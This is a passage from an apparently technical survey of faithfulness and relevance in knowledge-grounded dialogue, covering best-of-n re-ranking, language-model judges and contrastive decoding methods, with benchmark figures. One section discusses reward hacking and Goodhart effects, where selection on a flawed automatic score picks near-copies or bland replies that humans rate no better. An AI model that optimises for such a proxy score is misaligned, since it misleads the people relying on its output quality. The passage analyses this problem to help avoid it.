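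In another conversation, the pool did contain an honest reply. A person asked whether the novel *A Time to Kill*, published in 1989, is a thriller about murder, but the snippet was about *To Kill a Mockingbird*. PICK chose "It was published in 1960 by Harper Lee." Every fact in this reply comes from the snippet, but the reply is false because "it" refers to *A Time to Kill* in the conversation. Another candidate began "I'm not sure" and named *To Kill a Mockingbird*. Its KF1 was 0.52, against 0.63 for the chosen reply, so a modest penalty for ignoring the question might have changed the choice.

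### Selecting harder on a flawed score

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a scorer that ranks every reply correctly is always optimal for best-of-n selection. So if choosing from a larger pool makes the returned replies worse, the scorer must be ranking some replies incorrectly. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) lists over-optimisation, reward hacking and Goodhart's law among the names for this problem.

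Chawla and colleagues found signs of it when they edited the plans that T5 writes before its replies. They ranked training replies by a combined automatic score for faithfulness and relevance, then trained an editing model on the plans of the top and bottom 30 percent. The model replaced parts of new plans that were more typical of the bottom group. The table compares replies from unedited plans with replies from plans that went through nine rounds of editing. The combined scores are harmonic means of faithfulness and relevance.

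| Type of plan | Combined automatic score | Combined human score | Human relevance | Human faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 0.455 → 0.479 | 0.822 → 0.811 | 0.777 → 0.762 | 0.873 → 0.867 |
| Structural features | 0.466 → 0.490 | 0.787 → 0.787 | 0.748 → 0.719 | 0.830 → 0.870 |
| Both | 0.456 → 0.481 | 0.792 → 0.776 | 0.752 → 0.742 | 0.837 → 0.813 |

Editing raised the combined automatic score for every type of plan but never raised the combined human score. The differences in human scores are small for a study with 100 examples, so they don't prove that editing made replies worse. With structural features, human raters saw the usual trade-off of more faithfulness and less relevance.

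Chawla and colleagues noticed that the edited plans led to shorter and blander replies, which tend to score higher on DialoGPT, their measure of relevance. In one example, the original reply began with "i'm not sure" and then said that iguanas vary in length. The edited reply, "yes they can range in length including their tail", is shorter, but it drops the admission of uncertainty and no longer names the animal.

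Editing a plan is not the same as choosing among finished replies, but re-ranking can exploit the same weaknesses in a score. *Whether or Where?* (2026) works out when a larger pool starts to do harm. Let u be a reply's position in the model's score distribution, where 0 is the lowest-scoring reply and 1 the highest, and let Q(u) be the average true quality of replies at that position. If a system returns the highest-scoring of n independent samples, the expected true quality is

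V(n) = ∫₀¹ n uⁿ⁻¹ Q(u) du

As n grows, the factor n uⁿ⁻¹ concentrates the weight near u = 1. The effect of adding another sample depends mainly on replies near position 1 − 1/n, which is the top tenth when n is 10 and the top hundredth when n is 100. A score that ranks most replies well can therefore still fail in a large pool if the very highest scores go to replies that are not very good.

For example, suppose a model's replies range in true quality from 1 to 4. Five percent are near-copies with a quality of 2, 25 percent are good replies with a quality of 4, and the rest are weak replies with a quality of 1. The scorer correctly ranks weak replies last but ranks every near-copy above every good reply. The table is calculated from these invented figures.

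| Number of samples | Pool contains a good reply | System returns a good reply | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 1.80 |
| 5 | 76% | 61% | 3.04 |
| 10 | 94% | 57% | 3.11 |
| 20 | Over 99% | 36% | 2.71 |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 8% | 2.15 |

Quality peaks at about eight samples and then falls, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a near-copy. With 50 samples, the pool almost always contains a good reply, but the system returns one only 8 percent of the time. The result is still better than with a single sample, so comparing only 1 and 50 samples would make re-ranking look successful and hide the decline.

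The formula uses the final score only to order the replies, so stretching or compressing that score can't help. Changing the balance between KF1 and FED can help, because that changes the order. The formula also means that researchers don't need a separate human study for each pool size. If people rated every candidate in one large pool per conversation, researchers could estimate V(n) for every n up to the size of that pool. Wilie and colleagues collected human ratings only for pools of ten, so it is unknown whether PICK's real quality would rise, stay level or fall with more candidates.

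*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for imperfect scorers in general. A small n leaves too few good replies to choose from, while a large n gives errors in the score more influence, so n should be "large but not too large". *From Curiosity to Caution* proposes pessimistic selection, which marks down candidates whose scores are uncertain. KF1 is a fixed formula that doesn't estimate its own uncertainty, so PICK would need a different scorer or an additional model to use this method.

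*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) is more favourable to best-of-n. It measures success by win rate, how often the chosen reply beats one from a comparison model. By this measure, it proves that best-of-n is as good as any method up to a constant factor. Errors in the score are still more harmful as n increases. Win rate also ignores the size of each win or loss. A system that gives slightly better replies than the comparison model in nine conversations and a terrible one in the tenth has a high win rate, but its average quality may be lower than the comparison model's.

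### Language models as judges

A large language model can read the history, the snippet and the reply together, so it should be able to recognise that "The teams were Rutgers and Princeton" answers the question. Using one as the scorer might avoid many of PICK's errors. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models as scorers on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs of responses based on supplied texts. Most of the pairs are answers to questions, and the rest are summaries.

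Each pair tests one criterion. Some test whether the judge correctly identifies when a system should refuse to answer, and others test faithfulness, completeness (whether a response covers all the essential information) or conciseness. Completeness differs from relevance, but a reply that omits the information a person asked for fails on both. Every judge evaluated each pair twice, with the order of the responses swapped, and had to choose correctly both times, so random guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time.

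OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, scored highest, at 55.3 percent. On question answering, it scored 84.4 percent for faithfulness but only 48.4 percent for completeness. It did worst on conciseness, at 15.3 percent, which is below chance. Many of the conciseness pairs contrast a good answer with the same answer padded with direct quotations from the source. A re-ranker using such a judge could choose copied text for much the same reason as one that uses KF1.

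Xu and colleagues also used GPT-4o to check, from the explanations six of the judges gave, whether their correct verdicts were based on the right criterion. Counting only those that were, accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points on average. Combining the votes of three judges rarely did better than the best judge alone, and running the same judge ten times made little difference. But judges did better on shorter texts, so they may also do better on the single-sentence snippets in Wizard of Wikipedia.

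Later researchers trained models specifically for this kind of scoring. *RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025) trained scorers on 4,000 pairs of answers to questions, each with its source documents. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) used both general and legal examples. These scorers give each response a number, so the order of the responses doesn't matter and random guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The table shows the best model from each study on ContextualJudgeBench. Its three middle columns cover only questions and answers. Franzone and colleagues used a held-out test set of 373 pairs.

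| Scorer | Chance | Faithfulness | Completeness | Conciseness | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 25% | 84.4% | 48.4% | 15.3% | 55.3% |
| Coman and colleagues | 50% | 87.2% | 65.6% | 76.5% | 75.2% |
| Franzone and colleagues | 50% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 96.0% | 72.7% |

The different chance levels make o1 look worse than it is. It was right in at least one of the two orders for 68.3 percent of pairs and in both for 55.3 percent, so its average accuracy in a single order was 61.8 percent, the mean of those figures. The specialised scorers are much smaller models but still do better.

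All three are much better at judging faithfulness than completeness, and Franzone and colleagues' model judges completeness no better than chance. In 55 percent of the 40 errors they examined, the model failed to prefer the more complete response. It scores a response by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token lowers the score. This favours short responses, which helps with conciseness but can lead the model to choose one that leaves out what the person needs.

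None of these figures covers cases where faithfulness and completeness conflict. Xu and colleagues made sure that both responses in a completeness pair were faithful, and the benchmark never compares a faithful but incomplete response with a complete but partly unsupported one. Under the instructions, faithfulness comes first in such cases. Coman and colleagues' training data have a similar gap. The preferred answer to an answerable question is both factual and responsive, so the model never has to learn how much of one quality to give up for the other.

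Putting faithfulness first could work in a re-ranker, depending on how finely the judge scores it. If faithfulness is a continuous score, the system will choose a near-copy whenever it scores slightly higher than a paraphrase. If the judge only decides whether the snippet supports a reply, many candidates may pass, and the re-ranker can choose among them by relevance. But the judge must still identify supported replies accurately.

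More recent models are fairly good at these decisions when a reply contradicts the source. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *Eval-Pair Matrix*, changed one fact in the passages for each of 275 questions and had three models answer from the altered versions. In one case, a 48 percent rise in basketball attendance became 35 percent. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash then checked the answers against the original passages. Their F1 scores for detecting the planted errors ranged from 79.7 to 87.9 percent, depending on the judge and the model that wrote the answer.

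The judges caught 84.6 percent of the answers that simply adopted the false fact. That is a good rate for a single answer, but a re-ranker checks several candidates. If three candidates contain such an error and the judge's misses are independent, at least one will pass 39 percent of the time. The judges were about equally likely to catch errors in their own model's answers and in other models' answers, so a system could probably use the same model to write and judge its replies.

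An automatic judge can match people's average scores and still be a poor guide for re-ranking, which depends on the scores of individual replies. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), people and GPT-5.4 scored a student-advice chatbot's answers from 0 to 2. Their average scores for groundedness were almost the same, 1.632 from people and 1.667 from GPT-5.4. But Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on individual answers beyond chance (1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.400 for groundedness and 0.144 for correctness. A developer could still use this judge to estimate the chatbot's average groundedness.

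Other tests found similar problems. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a strong commercial judge detected hallucinations with 74.5 percent accuracy, while always giving the same verdict would have scored 58.1 percent. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports a small pilot study with questions that the supplied text only partly answers. Replacing the judge with a stronger model raised the measured rate of added claims in one model's answers from 0.25 to 0.56, although the answers were the same.

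Judges can also reject good replies. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that correctly answered a question about a species of dragon and quoted the supporting sentence. The judge gave the answer the minimum score of 1, while a human reviewer gave it 4. The researchers suspect that an added framing sentence caused the judge's error. This is a single case, but conversational replies often contain such sentences.

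### The cost of n candidates

Drawing ten samples means generating about ten times as many tokens as drawing one. The model can process the history and the snippet once and generate the samples in parallel, so the delay may grow much less than the computation. A beam search with ten beams already generates ten candidates, so PICK adds only the computation needed to score them.

Scoring time depends mainly on the scorer. Computing KF1 takes almost no time. FED estimates how likely each of its follow-up remarks is after each candidate, so m remarks and n candidates require n × m estimates. A language model that judges faithfulness and relevance separately needs 20 calls for ten candidates. A knockout among the ten takes nine comparisons, or 18 if the model judges each pair in both orders. Comparing every pair in both orders takes 90.

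Franzone and colleagues report that, on an Nvidia H100 data-centre processor, their scorer with 8 billion parameters scored about 52 pairs a minute and the one with 27 billion scored about 14. At those rates, scoring ten candidates would take roughly 6 and 21 seconds, a long wait in a conversation. The tests allowed inputs of up to 4,096 tokens, so one-sentence snippets should be faster to score. Leaving out a judge's written reasoning can also save time. In *FairJudge* (2026), a fast mode ran 12 to 13 times quicker than the full one with only a small loss of quality.

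Generating and scoring a hundred candidates instead of ten takes about ten times as much computation, but even with a perfect scorer, the extra ninety would improve replies less than the first ten. Using a better model may improve replies with less computation. In the human study, T5-small without re-ranking matched GPT-2 with PICK, and T5-small is the smallest of the original T5 models.

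## Changing token probabilities during decoding

A re-ranker can return only a finished candidate, but methods that change the probability of each next token can lead the model to a reply that ordinary decoding would almost never produce. (Online decoding with the noisy channel model comes close to this by steering the beam search.)

Most of these methods run the language model twice at every step, once with the snippet and once without it. Below, p₊(v) is the probability of the next token v with the snippet in the input, and p₋(v) is the probability without it. Both also depend on the dialogue history and the reply so far.

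### More randomness

The simplest way to reduce copying in replies is to sample more randomly. In *A Factuality and Diversity Reconciled Decoding Method for Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Generation*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2024) varied the temperature and the nucleus threshold on Wizard of Wikipedia. They measured faithfulness with FaithCritic, variety with distinct-2 (the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number in the replies), and copying by how much of each reply followed the snippet's wording in order. As randomness increased, the replies became more varied and copied less, but they were also less faithful.

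Varied responses are not necessarily relevant. In the same paper, GPT-4 also rates how coherent responses are with the conversation, on a scale from 1 to 3. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on *FaithDial*. DoGe is the paper's own method.

| Decoding | Distinct-2 | Faithful according to FaithCritic | Coherence (GPT-4) | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 39.0 | 36.5% | 2.40 | 1.02 |
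| Nucleus sampling (threshold 0.9) | 43.5 | 29.2% | 2.14 | 1.04 |
| Beam search, 3 beams | 40.0 | 46.2% | – | 1.58 |
| DoGe | 47.5 | 48.0% | 2.54 | 1.61 |

Nucleus sampling lowered both faithfulness and coherence compared with greedy decoding. So a system that samples more freely to avoid copying may become less faithful without producing replies that fit the conversation better.

Sampling seems to reduce faithfulness less in larger models. Yang and colleagues (2025) compared top-k sampling with greedy decoding on three sizes of Qwen 2.5. With sampling, the share of replies that HalluJudge accepted fell by 5.1 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 2.5 points for the 7-billion model and 0.3 points for the 14-billion model. Sampling reduced copying at every size. Larger models probably put less probability on wrong tokens, so sampling is less likely to pick one.

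### Switching the snippet on and off

DoGe, short for dynamic source-grounded decoding, hides the snippet for tokens that the model seems able to write without it. At each step it measures the model's confidence from the highest token probability, p_max, and the entropy H, which is high when the probability is spread over many tokens:

F = √(p_max / (H + 1)) − γ

Here γ is a threshold that the researchers set. The square root is 0.75 when p_max is 0.9 and H is 0.6, and 0.27 when p_max is 0.3 and H is 3. DoGe calculates F with and without the snippet. It leaves the snippet out if F is above zero without it, or if adding the snippet would make the model less confident. When it leaves the snippet out, it draws the next token by nucleus sampling.

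Otherwise, DoGe uses the snippet and re-scores the four most probable tokens. A token gains points if the model's attention links it strongly to the snippet, or if adding it makes the partial reply more similar to the snippet. It loses points for resembling tokens already in the reply, which discourages repetition. The token's own probability has a weight of only 0.25.

The researchers also tested DoGe with parts removed. When the snippet was always visible, faithfulness on *FaithDial* hardly changed (47.7 against 48.0 percent), but distinct-2 fell from 47.5 to 43.4. When they removed re-scoring, faithfulness fell to 35.1 percent. Hiding the snippet therefore increases variety, and re-scoring increases faithfulness.

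Beam search is more competitive with DoGe than it looks in the table. It was slightly more faithful on unfamiliar Wizard of Wikipedia topics (43.7 against 43.2 percent) and on Holl-E, a set of conversations about films (39.9 against 37.4 percent). DoGe has a clearer advantage in the variety of its responses.

Five annotators compared replies to 100 conversations for coherence with the context, engagingness and factual errors. The researchers report that DoGe made fewer factual errors than the other methods and that its replies were strongly relevant. But the annotators did not judge whether the snippet supported the replies. DoGe is designed to let the model add facts from its own memory, and the researchers praise one reply for including information beyond the snippet, which *FaithDial* defines as hallucination.

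### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding (CAD), which amplifies the difference that the snippet makes to each token:

p_CAD(v) ∝ p₊(v) × [p₊(v) / p₋(v)]^α

With α = 0, CAD is ordinary decoding. A larger α favours tokens that the snippet makes more probable. The earlier formula adds pointwise mutual information (PMI) to relevance, and CAD gives PMI a weight of 1 + α.

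CAD was designed for cases where a model trusts its memory over the text. Suppose the snippet says that Michael Jordan played 15 seasons, but the model remembers 14. With invented probabilities and α = 1, the calculation might be:

| Next token | p₊ | p₋ | p₊ × (p₊ / p₋) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14" | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.42 |
| "15" | 0.3 | 0.02 | 4.5 |

Ordinary greedy decoding picks the wrong number, and CAD picks the right one. The arithmetic is the same if the tokens are possible openings for the whole reply, with "Wow" in place of "14" and "Jordan" in place of "15". "Wow" suits the conversation and is probable even without the snippet, while "Jordan" is the snippet's first word. CAD therefore drops the friendly opening and starts to recite the snippet. It penalizes fitting responses as well as false memories because both are probable without the snippet.

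Shi and colleagues tested CAD on summaries and short answers, where this matters less. They used α = 0.5 for summaries and α = 1 for questions whose passages contradict what models have learned. On one set of such questions, CAD raised the accuracy of the 30-billion-parameter LLaMA from 9.6 to 37.7 percent. On news summaries, it raised the same model's factual consistency score from 76.8 to 87.8.

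In dialogue, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that CAD with α = 1 lowered coherence, measured by embedding similarity, by 0.8 to 4.5 points and increased copying in all six models they tested. The share of replies that HalluJudge accepted as faithful rose by 0.9 to 3.5 points in five models but did not change in the largest, Qwen 2.5 with 14 billion parameters, whose coherence fell slightly.

### PMI-based decoding

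Nandwani and colleagues use the same two probabilities in a method called PMI-Decode. It chooses the token with the highest value of

(1 − a) × log p₊(v) + a × log [p₊(v) / p₋(v)]

where a is between 0 and 1. This simplifies to log p₊(v) − a × log p₋(v). Dividing the logarithm of the CAD formula by 1 + α gives

log p₊(v) − [α / (1 + α)] × log p₋(v)

With greedy decoding, the two methods choose the same token whenever a = α / (1 + α). CAD with α = 1 corresponds to a = 0.5, and with α = 0.5 to a = 0.33.

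The main difference is that PMI-Decode considers only probable tokens, which it selects with a nucleus threshold p. It needs this restriction because a rare word can have a very high ratio. If p₊ is 0.0001 and p₋ is 0.0000001, the snippet has made the word a thousand times more probable, but the word is still too improbable to be a good choice.

Nandwani and colleagues varied both settings using a BART language model trained on *FaithDial*. The PMI score in the table measures faithfulness, and ROUGE-L measures overlap with the gold reply.

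| a | Threshold p | PMI score | ROUGE-L | Replies with grammatical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 6.9% |
| 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 10.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.39 | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 54.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 0.34 | 0.05 | Not measured |

The researchers did not count errors in the last row because the output was no longer English. They say the setting in the second row improves faithfulness without reducing relevance. However, the PMI score measures almost exactly what the method maximises, so an increase is nearly guaranteed. ROUGE-L is a poor measure of relevance, and grammatical errors rose by almost half. Still, a mild contrast does much less damage in the table than a strong one. The dialogue tests of CAD used the equivalent of a = 0.5 and didn't restrict the tokens in this way, so a gentler version might have lost less coherence.

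Q², which is more independent of the method, also improved. With beam search, it rose from 0.83 to 0.87 on FaithDial, from 0.68 to 0.73 on TopicalChat, and from 0.63 to 0.65 on MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations about government services. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the gold replies, fell from 0.404 to 0.389 on FaithDial, from 0.219 to 0.197 on TopicalChat, and from 0.488 to 0.473 on MultiDoc2Dial. It fell even though the researchers had chosen the settings for these comparisons to balance the PMI score and ROUGE-L, using the sum of the two on separate data.

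People rated replies to 50 conversations from MultiDoc2Dial and 50 from TopicalChat. PMI-Decode improved faithfulness by 15 percent on both datasets. The share of replies rated relevant rose from 72 to 75 percent on MultiDoc2Dial and fell from 70 to 67 percent on TopicalChat. With 50 conversations each, neither change is clear evidence of an effect, but the pattern is plausible. On MultiDoc2Dial's government questions, ordinary decoding sometimes produces a stock reply saying that no relevant information is available, because about 1,800 training examples contain it. For a person who had lost their car insurance while on active military duty, PMI-Decode replaced the stock reply with the procedure from the document, which was more faithful and more useful.

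Changing token probabilities helps less in casual conversation. Nandwani and colleagues found that their method couldn't respond properly to pleasantries such as "Hello!", where a document doesn't help. Running the model both with and without the document can also halve the number of replies a system produces in a given time.

### Collaborative Decoding

Collaborative Decoding (CoDe), from the 2025 paper by Yang and colleagues, starts by moving in the opposite direction from CAD. It mixes the two distributions instead of subtracting one from the other:

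p_mix(v) ∝ p₊(v)^m × p₋(v)^(1 − m)

The weight m is between 0 and 1 and changes at every token. In the PMI formula, m is the weight on PMI. Ordinary decoding uses a weight of 1, so mixing gives the snippet less influence. We would expect mixing alone to make replies more conversational and less faithful.

The weight depends on the model's confidence in each distribution and on how much the two disagree:

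m = δC₊ / (C₋ + δC₊)

C = √(p_max / H)

δ = 3 × exp(JSD)

C₊ and C₋ are the values of C with and without the snippet. In practice, CoDe adds a small constant to H to avoid division by zero. JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. If the model is equally confident with and without the snippet and the distributions agree, m is 0.75. Complete disagreement raises m to at most 0.89, so CoDe relies more on the snippet when it conflicts with the model's memory. If the distributions agree but the model is three times as confident without the snippet, m falls to 0.5.

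CoDe then re-scores the four tokens with the highest mixed probabilities:

score(v) = 0.4 × p_mix(v) + 0.3 × similarity(v) + 0.3 × attention(v)

The similarity term compares the model's internal representation of v with those of the snippet's tokens and takes the closest match. The attention term is the strongest attention link between v and any token in the snippet. Suppose "14" has a mixed probability of 0.5, a similarity of 0.7 and an attention of 0.2, while "15" has 0.35, 1.0 and 0.5. CoDe writes "15" because it scores 0.59, while "14" scores 0.47.

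Yang and colleagues call this step "reranking", but it ranks four possible next tokens, whereas PICK ranks complete candidate replies. CoDe adds one of the tokens to the reply and never revises it. The scoring can't take into account whether the finished reply will answer the person, and CoDe returns only one reply. However, the step can influence every word, while PICK can't change the candidates it ranks.

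The main results are for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on *FaithDial*. Coherence is measured by embedding similarity, and the last column is coverage divided by the square root of density.

| Decoding | Coherence | Accepted by HalluJudge | Non-copying use of the snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 57.3 | 86.9% | 30.0 |
| Top-k sampling | 57.2 | 75.3% | 34.5 |
| CAD | 52.8 | 90.4% | 21.7 |
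| CoDe | 57.6 | 90.8% | 29.9 |
| CoDe with equal weights in the mix | 57.5 | 89.2% | 32.1 |
| CoDe without token re-scoring | 58.0 | 85.5% | 33.9 |

CoDe matches CAD's faithfulness while keeping greedy decoding's coherence and level of copying. If these scores are right, greedy decoding was inside the trade-off frontier, and changing the token probabilities led to better replies. But sampling copies less than either CoDe or greedy decoding.

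The last row shows that the trade-off still exists within CoDe. Mixing alone makes replies slightly less faithful than greedy decoding and reduces copying, as expected from the formula. Token re-scoring then raises the share of replies that HalluJudge accepts by 5.3 points, but lowers coherence by 0.4 points and non-copying use by 4.0 points. The two steps work well together because mixing improves conversational style more than it reduces faithfulness, and re-scoring improves faithfulness more than it reduces conversational style. Compared with equal weights, the changing weights mostly move replies towards the snippet, which increases both copying and faithfulness.

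CoDe had a similar but smaller advantage on five other models. Compared with greedy decoding, the share of replies that HalluJudge accepted rose by 0.7 to 2.4 points, and coherence never fell. Copying was about the same in four models and increased in Mistral. The gain was smallest for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the largest model in the study, so stronger models may need the method less.

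### Did people find the replies relevant?

Five annotators compared CoDe with other decoding methods on 200 *FaithDial* conversations, choosing the better reply in each pair or calling the two similar. They preferred CoDe to every other method for faithfulness. For naturalness, they chose CoDe 1.5 times as often as greedy decoding and 1.9 times as often as nucleus sampling. For creativity, defined in their instructions as presenting knowledge in an interesting way that invites further conversation, they chose CoDe 1.25 times as often as greedy decoding and 5.5 times as often as CAD.

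None of these questions measures whether the reply answers the person. A natural, creative and faithful reply will often be relevant too, but the direct evidence on relevance comes from embedding similarity and ratings by a GPT-4 model. Embedding similarity mostly reflects topic, so CoDe's replies could score well on it without answering the person.

One of the paper's examples shows the difference between CAD and CoDe. A person says they are less of a basketball fan than they used to be but watched the Chicago Bulls in the 1990s. CAD's reply is "I see" followed by the snippet about Jordan's 15 seasons. CoDe's reply gives the same facts in a different order and asks whether the person likes the Bulls because of Jordan. This reply is just as faithful and clearly continues the conversation.

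In the other example, a person asks for Madonna's most famous songs, but the snippet lists albums. Greedy decoding names four songs, including "American Pie", a cover that the snippet doesn't support. CAD repeats the list of albums. CoDe begins "Of course! She's had many!", lists the same albums, correctly calls them albums and asks which song the person likes most. Its tone is much friendlier than CAD's, but it still doesn't answer the question.

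### Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search

Fidelity-Enriched Contrastive Search (FECS), a 2023 method, re-scores tokens without a second distribution. It takes the few most probable next tokens, adds points for similarity to the source text and subtracts points for similarity to what the model has already written. The penalty is meant to prevent repetition and comes from an earlier method called contrastive search. DoGe's re-scoring has a similar structure.

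In the *FaithDial* tests with Llama 2, FECS raised the share of replies that HalluJudge accepted from 86.9 percent with greedy decoding to 88.1 percent, while embedding similarity fell only from 57.3 to 56.8. But in the 2024 tests by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 rated the coherence of FECS replies at 2.17 out of 3, compared with 2.40 for greedy decoding, and their naturalness at 1.82, compared with 2.27. The two papers used slightly different prompts and settings, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that embedding similarity can stay almost level even when a judge model given the conversation rates the replies clearly lower. This is a reason to be careful with CoDe's coherence score as well.

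FECS was also the slowest of the eight methods in the 2024 timing test, at 2.15 seconds per reply. That is about twice as long as greedy decoding takes and a third longer than DoGe, which re-scores tokens only when it uses the snippet.

### KCTS

All the methods so far choose a token by how it looks at that moment. *KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023), short for Knowledge-Constrained Tree Search, explores possible continuations before choosing. It treats them as branches of a tree and searches them with Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from programs that play Go.

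A separate detector estimates whether a partial reply will still be faithful when it is complete. The researchers trained it on real replies and artificial hallucinations. They made some of the hallucinations by cutting a real reply short and having a language model finish it at a high temperature with the wrong snippet. The detector learned to label tokens 1 before the hallucination begins and 0 from then on, so that the harmless words at the start would not count as hallucinated.

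To choose one token, KCTS runs 50 simulations. Each one moves down the tree by picking the branch i with the highest value of

Vᵢ / nᵢ + 3 × pᵢ × √N / (1 + nᵢ)

Here Vᵢ / nᵢ is the detector's average score along that branch, nᵢ is the number of visits to it, N is the number of visits to its parent and pᵢ is the token's probability under the language model. The first term favours branches that have scored as faithful so far. The second favours probable tokens that the search has rarely tried. After 50 simulations, KCTS adds the most visited token to the reply and repeats the search for the next token. Relevance affects the search only through pᵢ, because the detector doesn't score it.

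Choi and colleagues applied KCTS to the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5, which had not been trained for this task. Three people rated 100 Wizard of Wikipedia replies on a scale of 1 to 3 and marked those that copied the snippet unnaturally. FUDGE is an earlier method that re-weights each token by a detector's score without looking ahead.

| System | Relevance | Faithfulness | Unnatural copies |
|---|---|---|---|
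| Flan-T5, nucleus sampling | 2.30 | 1.95 | 12% |
| Flan-T5 with FUDGE | 2.35 | 2.19 | 21% |
| Flan-T5 with KCTS | 2.55 | 2.37 | 17% |
| ChatGPT | 2.73 | 2.62 | 4% |

KCTS raised both relevance and faithfulness. Copying also increased, but it doesn't explain the gains, because relevance still rose from 2.31 to 2.61 and faithfulness from 1.81 to 2.24 when the researchers left out the copied replies. These human ratings are direct evidence that a method acting during decoding can improve both qualities, although two of the three raters were also authors on the paper, which weakens the evidence.

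The starting model, Flan-T5, was also poor. In one example, a person asks whether breeders succeeded in making goldendoodles suitable for people with allergies. Flan-T5 replies "That's true!", while KCTS replies that they are a great breed for such people because their coats don't shed. As with PICK and GPT-2, almost any sensible use of the snippet would have been an improvement. Without special decoding, ChatGPT did better than KCTS on every measure, although its prompt told it not to copy directly.

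With ordinary training on the task, Flan-T5 scored about the same as KCTS on automatic measures of coherence (92.4 against 92.8) and higher on grounding in the snippet (95.2 against 91.8). Its replies were also less similar to the snippet's text (37.8 against 51.9 percent). A developer who can train the model may therefore not need the search, although people did not rate the trained version.

For each token, the search runs the language model 50 times and the detector 50 times, so a reply of 32 tokens needs 1,600 passes through each. When KCTS chose only the first five tokens and ordinary sampling chose the rest, the automatic score for grounding rose from 75.7 to 85.9, compared with 91.8 for the full search. This was 63 percent of the gain for about a sixth of the search, so the opening of a reply seems to largely determine whether the rest will use the snippet.

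### Methods from 2026

More recent work tries to correct errors in what a model has memorised, as CAD does, but without CAD's side effects. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (Tao and Agrawal, 2026) studies cases where a model answers correctly on its own but incorrectly when given an unhelpful passage. In one example, a model correctly dates the normalisation of relations between the United States and China to January 1, 1979. Given a passage that mentions a major announcement in 1978, it answers 1978, with or without CAD.

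Their method chooses between three ways of decoding at each token. If the two distributions are similar and the model is confident without the passage, the method ignores the passage. Otherwise, if the model is confident with the passage, it decodes in the ordinary way. If neither condition holds, it uses a contrast like CAD's, which Tao and Agrawal found was rarely necessary. DoGe's switch works on a similar principle. But the aim here is a correct answer, and a system that answers from memory because the passage doesn't help is not faithful to the passage.

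Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, keep the contrast but divide it in two. When CAD removes the passage from a prompt, it also has to change the instruction to use the passage. Their method, factorized contrastive decoding, runs the model on the full prompt and on two altered versions. One has an opposite instruction, to ignore the passage, and the other has an unrelated passage. If ℓ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, and ℓ_D and ℓ_E are its log-probabilities under the two altered prompts, the score is

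s(v) = ℓ(v) + 1.0 × [ℓ(v) − ℓ_D(v)] + 0.5 × [ℓ(v) − ℓ_E(v)]

The instruction has the larger weight because it matters mainly when the passage contradicts the model's memory, so strengthening it should do little harm when the two agree.

Lee and colleagues tested six models on short-answer questions. On passages that contradict established facts, CAD raised the average score by 7.8 points and the new method raised it by 7.2. On ordinary passages, CAD lowered the score by 2.1 points, while the new method raised it by 0.8. On those passages, CAD gave wrong answers to 7.1 percent of the questions that ordinary sampling had answered correctly, compared with 3.7 percent for the new method. Averaged over both kinds of passage, the new method scored 3.8 points higher than Tao and Agrawal's, which implies that theirs scored only about 0.2 points higher than ordinary sampling.

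In one of CAD's errors, a person asks who plays Zooey in the film *I Love You, Man*, and the passage names the actor, Rashida Jones, and the character, Zooey Rice. Ordinary sampling gives the actor's name, but CAD gives "Zooey Rice". The actor's name is probable even without the passage, so CAD penalizes it, although the passage supports it. In dialogue, CAD can reject a fitting reply for the same reason.

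The new method takes 3.1 times as long as sampling, and it needs the model's token probabilities at every step. Some commercial services don't provide these, so Tao and Agrawal could test GPT-5.2 only with ordinary decoding. Candidate re-ranking needs only the finished replies, unless its scorer uses the model's own probabilities. Lee and colleagues say that prompts with passages spread over several turns would need to be altered differently, and they leave longer answers to future work. Their results show that a contrast can be less destructive in question answering, but the researchers didn't test whether it would preserve the acknowledgements and follow-up questions that CAD removes from conversation.
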